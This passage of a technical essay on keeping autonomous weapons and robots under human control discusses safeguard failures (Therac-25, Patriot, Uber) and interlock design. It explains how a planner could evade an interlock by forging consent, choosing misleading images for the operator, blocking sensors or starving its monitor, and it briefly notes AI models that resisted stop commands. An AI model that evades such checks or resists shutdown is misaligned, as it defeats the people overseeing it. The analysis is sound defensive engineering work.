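DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a survey run between 2020 and 2022, in which 839 respondents estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2 per cent of machines. It is hard to tell whether this lower figure reflects a real decline, because the new survey covered many industries and concerned machines rather than individual devices. In wood and metal processing alone, the estimate was 39.6 per cent. Just over half of the respondents knew of a case in which a superior had been aware of a defeated safeguard. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports that defeating safeguards is thought to cause about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany.

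Inspecting a new machine before it leaves the manufacturer cannot catch safeguards that are disabled later. Somebody has to inspect the machine in use, preferably without warning, or its control system has to detect that a safeguard is not working and keep the machine from running. Designers can also remove the temptation to disable safeguards by providing a safe way to do the awkward jobs.

The patrol drone's owner may be much more tempted to override its safety constraints than a machinist who wants to finish a batch early. If twenty vehicles attack the base at once, asking for consent to each shot may seem intolerably slow, and the order to stop asking may come from a general. The German surveys suggest that a rival state should not find an owner's written rules very reassuring, since the factories already had rules and guards.

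### A command reaches the dangerous function by another path

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Clinics in the United States and Canada installed eleven of them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries.

The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine could treat shallow tumours with an electron beam or convert the beam into X-rays to reach deeper ones. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment, so the beam had to stay off unless the turntable was in the correct position. On the previous model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks enforced safe operation. Leveson and Turner explain that AECL relied more on software for the Therac-25 and decided not to duplicate all of this hardware.

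The software checked the machine's state before switching on the beam, but several of its tasks read and changed the same memory without proper coordination. If an operator entered or corrected data at certain moments, the beam could come on while the machine was set up wrongly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also learned that some keys operators normally used for editing could start the exposure. In each case, a command could reach the beam without a reliable check, and there was no separate device to stop it.

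The comparison with the Therac-20 is about as close to a controlled experiment as accident records can provide. The Therac-20's software contained related faults, but its hardware interlocks prevented any injuries, so nobody noticed the faults until after the Therac-25 accidents.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis apparently left out software errors. The analysts put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without giving a reason for the number. The company's quality assurance manager later told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he said he meant hours of use. Many hours of normal use are weak evidence against a fault that appears only when somebody presses a key within a very short interval.

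A separate hardware device that blocked the beam unless the turntable was in position would have caught the wrong settings. After the second overdose, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault, and claimed that its repair had made the machine safer by five orders of magnitude. A consultant to the clinic recommended an independent position sensor for the turntable, and in November Canada's radiation protection bureau asked AECL for more hardware interlocks. Four of the six overdoses came after that request.

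By the summer of 1987, the planned repairs included the turntable sensor and a circuit that shut off the beam after one dangerous pulse of radiation. Leveson and Turner recount that an FDA official wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem, but was confident the new safety features would prevent another catastrophe. The same reasoning supports a separate interlock for the patrol drone, provided an engineer traces every connection that can power its firing circuit, including any used for maintenance.

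Hardware safeguards are not always independent of software, however. Leveson points out in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written three decades after the accidents, that software often controls the hardware backups still in use. A relay on the drone's gun gives little protection if the planner's computer can close it.

### Somebody changes the software later

The Therac-25 also shows how hard it is to rely on successive repairs. AECL's engineers found a software fault after two overdoses at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986. The company and the FDA were still working on the correction plan in January 1987 when a different software fault led to an overdose in Yakima, Washington. The plan went through five revisions. Late in the process, an FDA reviewer noticed that the test data for one repair appeared to show it did not work. AECL replied that a technician had filled in the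 form incorrectly, and promised to repeat the test.

At a meeting in March 1987, the clinics' representatives complained that nobody independent had evaluated the software. AECL's quality assurance manager said that this might not be possible and that users would not get the source code. The clinics therefore had to rely on AECL's account of what each new version did, much as a rival state would have to rely on the drone owner's account of an update.

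Uber also changed its software after the Tempe crash. The new version kept a record of an object's movement even when the classification changed, and used the maximum allowed braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable collision. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new version would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber made this claim about a crash it had already studied in detail, but if it is roughly right, two cars that looked identical from the outside would have behaved very differently because of their software.

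These changes were meant to make the machines safer, and neither case shows an update removing a working constraint. But both show that a machine's safety can depend on which software version it runs. A later update could undo Uber's improvements just as invisibly, whether by mistake or on purpose. Catching such a change requires repeating the safety tests for every new version and confirming that machines in the field run the version that passed. The tests are also reliable only if the software behaves the same way under test as in ordinary use, which Volkswagen's emissions software did not.

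### A human consents without judging

Uber relied on a human operator to handle emergencies that its software could not. The operator in Tempe looked down towards the bottom of the centre console 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her phone was streaming a television programme. The NTSB considered such distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune. It had recordings from a camera facing the operator but seldom reviewed them. Checking even a sample might have shown Uber that its human safeguard was unreliable.

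The patrol drone's operator has to act before the gun can fire, but this safeguard fails if the operator approves whatever the computer suggests. The closest military example is the Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side, killing three crew members. One was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. According to a Ministry of Defence summary quoted by The Register (2004), the battery mistook it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The other was a US Navy jet, which the Patriot system classified as a ballistic missile.

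The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found several causes of the Patriot friendly-fire incidents. The radio system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and the batteries received little information from other air-defence systems. The Patriot's operating procedure was also largely automatic, and its operators had learned to trust the software. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

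This training made sense for a heavy missile attack, when crews would have little time to question each alarm. But the batteries engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles in a campaign with about 41,000 coalition flights. Suppose the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and a crew that approved every alarm would be firing at its own side almost a third of the time.

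The public summary does not show how much thought each crew gave to its decision, and the full report is classified. The shootings are therefore stronger evidence that the system encouraged trust than that particular people consented blindly. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to support this. It did not recommend abandoning automation, which crews would still need when facing many missiles at once.

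The identification system had already performed poorly in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that this had never led to a proper repair. To catch excessive trust as well, testers would have to present crews with a few real threats and some false alarms among thousands of friendly flights, then count how many false alarms the crews rejected. The patrol drone's operator could take a similar test. If she approves pictures of farm tractors as readily as pictures of armed trucks, the interlock will still accept every consent message she sends, because each one is genuine and fresh. Research on rushed and automatic consent can help testers decide how much time and information she needs.

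## Writing human control as a requirement that can be checked

To test for the "control and human judgment" discussed in Geneva, engineers need a statement that is either true or false of each shot. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) describes four steps for this kind of work: finding out what the people involved need, writing it as a formal requirement, modelling the system, and verifying that the model meets the requirement. Only the last step is purely mathematical. A mistake in the second step can go unnoticed through modelling and verification, because a proof can be valid even when the requirement is wrong.

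### A rule about the past

A requirement for human control can take the same form as an office approval rule. Basin's *Policy Monitoring in First-order Temporal Logic* gives the example of an institute whose employees may publish a report only if their manager approved it within the previous ten days. The patrol drone needs a similar rule. It may fire on target x only if a named operator consented to firing on x within the last T seconds and has not withdrawn that consent.

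Engineers can write this in temporal logic, a notation for the order and timing of events:

□ ∀x ( fire(x) → ∃o ( named(o) ∧ ( ¬withdraw(o, x) S≤T consent(o, x) ) ) )

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ | At every moment |
| ∀x | For every target x |
| fire(x) | The gun fires at x now |
| → | If the left side is true, the right side must be true too |
| ∃o | There is at least one person o for whom the following is true |
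| named(o) | o is on the list of authorised operators |
| ∧ | And |
| ¬ | Not |
| consent(o, x) | The interlock receives o's consent to an attack on x |
| withdraw(o, x) | The interlock receives o's withdrawal of that consent |
| S≤T | "Since": the right side was true at some moment in the last T seconds, and the left side has been true at every moment after that |

Suppose T is ten seconds and the operator consents at noon. A shot eight seconds later complies with the rule, and a shot eleven seconds later breaks it. If she withdraws consent after five seconds, the shot at eight seconds breaks the rule too.

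The order of the two sides around S matters. *Efficient Runtime Monitoring with Metric Temporal Logic* (2013) uses the usual order, as does the table. *Maris* (2025), which applies such rules to groups of AI agents, swaps them in its summary of the notation. An engineer who read the drone's formula that way would build an interlock that gives the permit signal whenever nobody is withdrawing consent at that instant, even if nobody has ever consented.

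The formula also has two gaps that are easy to miss in the English sentence. If consent and withdrawal arrive at the same instant, the gun may still fire, because S covers only withdrawals after the consent. A single consent allows any number of shots for T seconds, although the operator is supposed to consent to each one. Designers can close the first gap by giving withdrawal priority over simultaneous consent, and the second by having the interlock record a withdrawal as soon as the gun has fired.

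The law doesn't specify a value for T, so somebody has to choose one. If T is ten seconds, a truck travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 140 metres in that time, which may be enough to bring it beside a market that was not in the operator's picture. If T is one second, a slow radio link may use up most of it.

For each target, the interlock needs to store only the time of the latest consent that nobody has withdrawn, not the full history of events. *SoK* (2026), a survey of intrusion detection, notes that a computer can check simple past-time formulas with a fixed amount of memory, however long the record grows. This helps keep the trusted part small.

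Under the formula, silence counts as refusal. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with its opposite in computer trials. In one task, a lunar rover repairing a power unit could take a module from a second unit that was still running. This would permanently damage a connector, so the rover needed approval from Earth, and a reply took about five minutes to arrive. One rule let the rover act only once it knew Earth had approved, while the other let it act unless it knew Earth had refused. Over 28,000 trials, the rover never removed the module before approval under the first rule. Under the second, it removed the module before the reply arrived in 27,999 of 28,000 trials, and Earth would have refused in 14,169 of those. The trials don't show how to choose T, because Earth's approval could not expire or be withdrawn.

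### Limits and an abort

Designers can add the American directive's limits of time and area, and a limit on target type, to the right side of the formula:

inside(x, A) ∧ type(x, K) ∧ once≤D start

Here A is the permitted area, K is the list of permitted target types, and "start" is a human's activation of the mission. The operator "once≤D" means that an event, here the activation, happened within the last D seconds. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, by Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, uses the same operator to limit how much a user withdraws within 30 days.

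The limit on duration is the easiest to enforce because it needs only a trustworthy clock. To enforce the limit on area, the interlock needs the target's location, and an enemy may jam or fake satellite navigation signals. The limit on target type is harder still. If the interlock relies on the drone's image recognition to distinguish a tank from a tractor, that software becomes part of the trusted part, which is meant to stay small. Designers could ask the operator to confirm the type instead, but then the limit depends on her judgment.

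An abort needs its own formula:

□ ∀x ( fire(x) → ¬( ¬rearm S≥δ abort ) )

Delta (δ) is the longest acceptable delay, and S≥δ works like S≤T except that the event on the right must be at least δ seconds old. The gun must therefore not fire if an abort arrived δ or more seconds ago and nobody has rearmed it since. The delay starts when the interlock receives the abort, which may be after the operator presses the button. If an enemy jams the radio, the abort may never arrive, but no new consent arrives either, so the gun stops firing at most T seconds after the last consent, though bullets already in flight can't be recalled.

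### The same permit signal whatever the planner does

The consent formula can be satisfied even when nobody has consented. Suppose the planner can write to the memory where the interlock stores consent messages, much as different tasks in the Therac-25's software could change the same data. The planner could then insert a false consent, the interlock's log would satisfy the formula, and the gun would fire. To exclude this, the requirement has to specify what may influence the permit signal.

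Goguen and Meseguer introduced a suitable concept, non-interference. One group of users does not interfere with another through certain commands if the first group's use of those commands never affects what the second group sees. The test is whether deleting those commands by the first group from any possible sequence would leave what the second group sees unchanged. One of their examples is a policy under which only a designated security officer can change what users are permitted to do.

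In the drone, the planner's commands are the ones to delete, and the firing circuit is what "sees" the result:

permit(h) = permit(h without P)

Here h is any history of inputs to the interlock, consisting of the operator's messages, trusted-sensor readings, clock ticks, and the planner's output. "h without P" is the same history with the planner's output deleted, and permit(...) is the signal the interlock gives at the end of the history. If the equation holds for every history, changing the planner's output while the other inputs stay the same does not change the permit signal.

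This is a precise way to state that other objectives cannot override the constraint. If engineers made destroying a truck a thousand times more valuable to the planner, the same messages and readings would still produce the same signal. The warehouse robot has no operator, but its equation is otherwise the same, so its permit signal depends on the scanner and not on how late the delivery is.

A permit signal that is always on would also satisfy non-interference, since the planner cannot change it. The drone therefore needs both requirements, one limiting when the signal may appear and the other limiting what may influence it. A rival should also ask for the exact equation that defines non-interference. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues compared formally verified systems and found that their definitions differ, often in small ways that make it harder to tell what they imply for security.

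### What the planner can still influence

The planner can choose when to fire while the permit signal is on, which is a reason to keep T short. The planner can also influence the signal indirectly, through the operator and the drone's surroundings.

Goguen and Meseguer's method can express a rule that lets the planner influence the operator and the operator influence the permit signal, but forbids the planner to influence the signal directly, because the method does not assume that influence passes along a chain. The patrol drone needs such a rule because the operator cannot judge a target without pictures from the drone. But the planner decides when to alert her, which picture to send and how to label it. If engineers trained the planner to maximise the number of trucks destroyed, it might learn to send the frames in which a drainpipe looks most like a machine gun. Her consent would still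 be genuine and fresh each time, so the drone would meet both requirements. Sending her raw video that the planner cannot edit would help, although the planner would still control where the camera points.

The planner can also move the machine so that a sensor gives a false reading. Suppose the warehouse robot carries a tall crate that blocks its scanner's view of a person in the aisle. The scanner detects nobody, so the interlock gives the same permit signal as in an empty aisle, and the equation still holds.

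Huang and colleagues' guarantee has the same weakness. It holds for any planner, but only if the sensor readings are correct, and the planner chooses where the rover takes some of them. In their tests with accurate readings, the rover took no dangerous irreversible action in 21,000 trials. It took such an action in 2 of 1,000 trials when 5 per cent of readings were wrong, and in 4 of 1,000 when 10 per cent were wrong. These rates are low, but the errors were random, and a planner that gained from a blocked sensor might block it every time.

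### Consent without judgment

Even a flawless interlock shows only that an authorised person pressed a button in time, whereas weighing civilian harm requires an informed decision. In a Geneva statement quoted in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020), the United States similarly said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little, if any, judgment. *Box V* (2026), by Stop Killer Robots, likewise treats users' functional understanding of a weapon as a key component of human control, although the group wants a treaty that the United States opposes.

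Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, say human control has three purposes: to stop a malfunction from becoming an unlawful attack, to make somebody accountable, and to ensure that a moral agent makes the decision. The consent formula helps most with accountability, because it ties each shot to a named person. If that person approves everything, she prevents few errors and may be blamed for decisions she barely made.

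Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a computer's advice even when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers often ask participants for an answer, show them the computer's suggestion, and let them change their answer. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports such an experiment, in which the AI also explained its suggestions. Among participants with no prior experience of AI who read text explanations, 73.3 per cent of those whose first answer was right switched to the AI's wrong one. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, 76.7 per cent switched. The explanations hardly helped these people tell good advice from bad. Among participants with prior experience, the figures were 36.9 and 51.1 per cent, so they resisted more of the bad advice but also rejected about half of the good.

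This poses a problem for Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal that weapons explain their suggestions to operators. Trained operators might do better than the participants in a general study of AI advice, but testers would have to show this for the specific drone and the explanations it gives.

Other experiments have used military tasks. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), participants identified aircraft and could then change their answers after advice from an AI or a human. In most versions of the task, participants who had done better in practice rounds switched less often. That suggests training in recognising targets can reduce dependence on the AI, though people who switch less may also ignore good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares participants from the US Military Academy with members of the general public, each of whom was shown ten aircraft. The researchers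 varied the accuracy of the AI's advice and how confident it appeared. Testers could give the patrol drone's operators the same task with pictures of vehicles, and count the changes that corrected an answer separately from those that made it wrong.

The patrol drone's operator is in a worse position than these participants because she sees the computer's label before she forms her own view. Her screen could hide the label until she enters what she thinks the vehicle is.

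The best-known allegations of hurried human approval of targets in war concern Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender marked Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and added nothing as a human except a stamp of approval. According to the report, officers often checked little more than whether the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

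The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met international law and the military's own rules. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot compare their account with records of the reviews. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, since people ordered the strikes. But if the officers' account is accurate, a rule requiring only human approval would have done little to prevent the errors they described.

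### Seconds and targets per operator

One response is to set a minimum time for each review and a maximum number of targets per operator. The interlock can enforce both if it records when the picture reached the operator's screen and when she consented. With a 90-second minimum, one operator could approve at most 40 targets an hour. If twenty vehicles attacked the base at once, she would need half an hour to approve them all, so the drone's owner would have to employ more operators or demand an exemption.

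A minimum review time is easy to check, but an operator can wait 90 seconds without looking at the screen. The time she needs also varies with the target. She may need ten seconds to assess a lone armoured vehicle in an empty desert, but several minutes and a second camera to assess a pickup truck beside a market. A minimum still rules out the worst cases, since nobody can weigh the harm to people on a crowded street in two seconds.

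The share of suggestions an operator rejects is harder to interpret. If she approves 99 per cent, she may be approving blindly, or the computer may be right 99 per cent of the time. Planting false targets, as in the test for Patriot crews, avoids this ambiguity, provided the gun cannot fire on them. But if an operator rejects all 20 false targets, her true error rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that it is below 1 per cent, she would have to reject about 300 without a mistake. A test with tractors also measures only whether she can recognise a tractor, which is a small part of judging whether an attack is lawful.

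### Different rules for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single standard for all weapons. They adapt a scale of five levels from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey. Each level would need a different condition in the interlock:

| Level | Roles of human and program | Condition for the permit signal |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack | A human's order for that target |
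| L2 | A program suggests targets and a human chooses | A human's choice from the list |
| L3 | A program selects a target and a human approves | Recent consent to that target |
| L4 | A program selects and attacks, and a human can stop it | No abort |
| L5 | A program attacks according to the mission's goals | Activation and any preset limits |

The proposal would make L1 and L2 the default and let states agree on exceptions. L3 could be acceptable if humans had already chosen the targets during planning, or in places without civilians, such as a desert or the high seas. The proposal would limit L4 to purely defensive systems, such as Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets. It would rule out L5 unless the limits on space and time were so tight that every targeting decision could be traced to a human. Features that make a weapon less predictable, such as learning or loitering in search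 of targets, would count in favour of L1 or L2.

The patrol drone is at L3 and loiters near a road that civilians use, so it would fail the default standard even though a human orders every shot. Its owner could move it to L2 by making the computer show several targets at once, but choosing between two bad suggestions does not necessarily take more judgment than rejecting one. The owner might also argue that guarding a base is purely defensive and so qualifies for the exception that allows L4. Amoroso and Tamburrini's examples are all systems that intercept incoming shells and rockets, which is very different from shooting at trucks, but a treaty would have to spell out that difference.

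Grading control can accommodate systems like Iron Dome, whose operators may have only seconds to respond. A rule strict enough for a street full of civilians would make Iron Dome useless, and states that depend on such systems would refuse to sign. But every exception has a boundary to argue over, and a setting can change during a mission. An interlock can check whether the drone is inside a zone marked as desert on a map, but not whether traders have set up a market there since noon.

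Armed forces can also tighten human control over an existing weapon, as Britain did with its Brimstone missile. An early version searched for targets by itself within an area chosen by its operator. Britain's rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow this, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a human select the target with a laser. The modified missile has both modes. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that states declare which weapons they want to exempt from the default and why. For a missile like Brimstone, the declaration would have to cover each mode separately, and a rival would need evidence of which mode the operator had used in a given attack.

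## Building an interlock that other objectives cannot outweigh

The most obvious way to keep a planner from taking a dangerous action is to penalize the action, but a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. Suppose a patrol drone's planner gains 10 points for shooting at a truck and estimates a 2 per cent chance that the shot would break a rule. The designers have set the penalty for a violation at 400 points. The expected penalty is 0.02 × 400, or 8 points, so the shot comes out 2 points ahead and the planner, working as designed, takes it.

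### Raising the penalty

A penalty above 500 points would prevent this shot. But if a commander doubles the value of trucks the next morning, the penalty has to exceed 1,000, and even more if the planner underestimates the risk.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) proves a general version of this for an AI agent under human oversight. A finite penalty guarantees safe behaviour if it exceeds C/η, where C is the most the agent could lose by behaving safely, and η is the minimum probability that an unsafe strategy leads to a violation. For the drone, C is 10 points and η is 0.02, which gives the 500 points. The weak spot is η, because nobody can list every possible strategy to find the smallest risk. If the planner finds a strategy that breaks the rule only once in 100,000 attempts, the penalty has to exceed a million points.

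Many designers make the penalty grow with the size of the violation, but a small violation can then still raise the machine's score. Suppose the warehouse robot gains 10 points for every metre it intrudes into its safety distance, and loses 100 times the square of the intrusion. It scores highest by intruding 5 centimetres, which gains 0.5 points and loses 0.25. Raising the multiplier from 100 to 1,000 shrinks the best intrusion to 5 millimetres, but no finite multiplier brings it to zero. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties like this one typically match a true constraint only as the multiplier goes to infinity. Very large multipliers also make training erratic and can leave the machine too cautious to do its job.

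A penalty for breaking a constraint can even encourage a robot to break it. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes this problem in a common training method that scales down the robot's rewards when it breaks a constraint. The method also scales down negative rewards, such as a penalty for some other undesirable behaviour. If a violation halves all rewards, a 4-point penalty becomes a 2-point penalty, so the robot can gain by breaking the constraint. In the worst case, the penalty disappears entirely. The remedy was to use only positive rewards, so that a violation could only reduce the robot's reward.

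### Removing the action

Designers can instead set a limit that the planner must respect while it maximises its score:

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here π is the planner's strategy, J is its expected score, J_c is the expected number of violations, and d is the limit. With this approach, called constrained optimisation, designers don't have to guess how heavily to penalise a violation. But it limits only the average number of violations. If d is one violation per 100 missions and a certain shot carries a 2 per cent risk, the planner can take that shot in half its missions and stay within the limit. Some methods instead limit the average over the worst outcomes, which gives more weight to rare disasters. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) distinguishes such "soft" constraints from methods that allow only strategies with no violations.

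An interlock works differently because it removes the dangerous action from the set the planner can carry out:

choose the best action a from A(permit)

When the permit signal is off, the action set A contains everything the drone can do except fire, no matter how high a value the planner assigns to the truck. This design implements the non-interference requirement.

This approach relies on something other than the planner to detect when an action is dangerous. If that detection is wrong, the machine either does harm or fails to do useful work. A penalty, by contrast, lets the planner weigh a small risk against a large benefit, which is often what people want. A delivery robot, for example, could never move if it had to avoid all risk. Removing an action makes most sense when the harm is severe and a simple test can identify it.

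### A planner, a monitor, a switch and a backup

Cutting the power is the simplest response to danger, but many machines need to do something active, such as brake or turn. Engineers often use the Simplex architecture for this, which *GURU* (2026) traces to work by Lui Sha in 2001. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it as a way to test new controllers on machines where a mistake would be dangerous. It repeats the same steps many times a second:

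1. The planner, which nobody has verified, proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts where the command would take the machine by the next check.
3. If the machine could still reach safety from there, a switch passes the command on.
4. If not, the switch ignores the planner and connects a simple backup controller.

Suppose the warehouse robot's monitor checks ten times a second. The robot is moving at 2 metres per second towards a person who is walking towards it at 1.6, and they are 3.2 metres apart. Another tenth of a second at full speed would leave 2.84 metres between them. Braking takes one second, during which the gap would shrink by 2.6 metres, so the switch passes the planner's command. At the next check, another tenth of a second at full speed would leave only 2.48 metres, so the switch connects the backup controller, which applies the brakes. The robot stops about 24 centimetres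 from the person.

The backup controller only has to keep the machine safe, not carry crates or find the shortest route. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. Because its job is narrower, the backup can be simple enough for engineers to examine completely. A second copy of the planner would be a poor backup even if it worked well most of the time. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that copies of a learned component share its design faults, so both could miss the same person at the same moment.

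The guarantee also depends on timing. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) stresses that Simplex keeps a machine safe only if the monitor and backup run correctly in every control cycle. If they share a processor with the planner, the planner can keep them from running on time by using up the processor's time, even if it never proposes a dangerous command. Engineers can give the monitor its own processor and make the permit signal expire unless the monitor renews it, so that the robot stops if the monitor freezes.

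Verifying the backup in advance is sometimes too difficult, particularly for a group of fast aircraft. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaced that proof with checks made while the machine is running. In one case study, the neural networks controlling a group of F-16s sometimes produced unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. The checking software and its model of the aircraft must now be verified instead of the backup, which makes them the most important items in the trusted part.

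### Building the monitor from a rule

Reinforcement learning trains a planner by trial and error, so an unprotected planner learns about dangerous actions partly by taking them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced the shield, a component that blocks such actions. Engineers write the safety rule in temporal logic, the notation used for the drone's consent formula, and supply a rough model of the machine's surroundings. A program then works out which actions would break the rule or make breaking it unavoidable later. When the planner picks one of those actions, the shield substitutes a safe one, such as a right turn in an example from *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

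The shield doesn't depend on how the planner works, so engineers can retrain the planner without rebuilding the shield. In most of the original experiments, shielding also improved the planner's learning. The main drawback is that a shield relies on a model of the environment. If the warehouse robot's shield assumes people walk no faster than 1.6 metres per second, it won't protect someone who runs. The original paper argues that some such model is needed whenever the safety of an action depends on the situation.

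### Correcting a command

Simplex and shields often replace the planner's command entirely. A safety filter can instead change it as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula h that is positive when the machine is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. The filter allows only commands that satisfy this inequality:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that the designers choose. The margin h may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it approaches zero. If the machine starts out safe and always obeys the inequality, h never becomes negative.

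Suppose the warehouse robot must stay at least half a metre from someone who is standing still. Then h is the distance minus 0.5, and if α is 1 per second, the inequality limits the robot's speed in metres per second to the value of h. At a distance of 2 metres the robot may approach at 1.5 metres per second, and at 1 metre it may approach at 0.5. If the planner asks for 2 metres per second, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

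minimise (v − v_planner)² subject to v ≤ αh

The filter outputs the permitted speed closest to the one the planner requested. With a single speed, it takes the smaller of the request and the limit. For an arm with several joints, a computer usually has to solve a quadratic program at every step. The inequality that defines the permitted speeds has no term for the task, so a late delivery can't loosen it.

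However, the robot may be unable to carry out any command the filter permits. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second from 2 metres away, the inequality requires the robot to back away at 0.1 metres per second, which it can't do if there is a shelf behind it. Designers therefore have to show that a permitted command always exists within the machine's physical limits, which is hard for a complex machine.

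Careful mathematics can also make a filter simpler. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) tested two filters in an aircraft simulation. One enforced limits on roll rate and sideslip but let the sideways acceleration exceed its limit. The other enforced all three limits with the same two control inputs, and it needed only fixed multiplications and two operations that clamp a number to a range. An engineer can check such a program much more easily than one that solves an optimisation problem in flight.

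### Fourteen tests on an F-16

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a physical trial at Edwards Air Force Base in September 2024. The team installed a filter called Guardrails on a modified F-16 and asked the pilot to try to break the filter's limits. The team believes this was the first use of a control barrier function on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

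A jet can't stop in mid-air, so the backup is a level 180-degree turn. Guardrails constantly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began that turn now, and takes the smallest safety margin along the predicted path as h. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh)

Far from any limit, λ is almost zero and the pilot flies normally. At the edge of safety, λ is 1 and the pilot's command has no effect. In between, the pilot has partial control. If β is 1 and h is 0.7, for example, the pilot's command contributes about half. This method avoids the quadratic program and works within the aircraft's limited ability to turn and climb.

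In one test, the filter had to keep the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through the ceiling and then the floor. In others, the pilot flew towards an invisible boundary, sometimes while diving towards the altitude floor. The aircraft completed all 14 test points over five flights without crossing the boundary or the altitude limits.

The aircraft did exceed its g-force limits by fractions of a g. The filter had kept its commands within the limits, but the real aircraft responded less precisely than the simplified model, which also ignores wind. A guarantee of this kind applies to the aircraft only to the extent that the model matches it. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft also bobbed up and down as control passed back and forth.

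Fourteen successes are encouraging, but even if the trials were independent, the failure rate could still be up to 19 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Singletary also runs a company that sells this type of technology. And a pilot who pulls hard on the stick tests the system less thoroughly than a planner that can search millions of simulated flights for a mismatch between the model and the aircraft.

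The patrol drone's flight controls could use such a filter to stay over the base, but its gun can't, because a shot can't be partly fired. The gun needs a permit signal that is either on or off.

### Robots run by large models

Some newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. An engineer could probably make such a robot safer by adding "never move when someone is within three metres" to the instruction, or by training the model on thousands of examples of stopping for people, but neither method is an interlock.

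In such a robot, the same calculation pursues the task and applies the rule, producing a single stream of commands. If engineers apply the test for non-interference by deleting the planner's output, nothing is left to give or withhold a permit signal. Training makes violations rarer in situations that resemble the training examples, but doesn't establish what will happen in others. A written rule is one input among many, and the model may give more weight to another, such as an urgent request or the text on a crate. Some AI models have also resisted commands to stop in certain tests.

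A trained rule can still cover situations that a simple interlock cannot. For example, a model trained on scenes of people with raised hands might recognize that a man is surrendering, which a distance sensor cannot do. Training is also likely to reduce how often the interlock has to intervene. It is a useful extra layer, as long as nobody relies on it as the final safeguard.

Developers therefore place conventional controllers beneath the model. The model proposes a movement, a safety filter adjusts it, and lower-level electronics limit speed and force or cut the power. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes two such filters, neither of which requires changes to the model. Hu and colleagues' filter uses geometry to prevent collisions, and Brunke and colleagues' filter also covers dangers that depend on what an object is. The filter in *VLPSA* (2026) protects the robot's full body, and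 *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) deals with moving obstacles.

Dangers that depend on what an object is are harder to guard against. A laser scanner can detect that an object is 40 centimetres away, but establishing that it is a laptop, and that the robot shouldn't carry a full cup over it, takes image recognition. The recognition software then becomes part of the trusted part, as with the drone's limit on target types. If the filter gets its description of the scene from the planner, it is no longer separate from the planner as the designers intended. These filters are also research projects, so they aren't evidence of what protects any particular robot on sale.

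### Arkin's ethical governor

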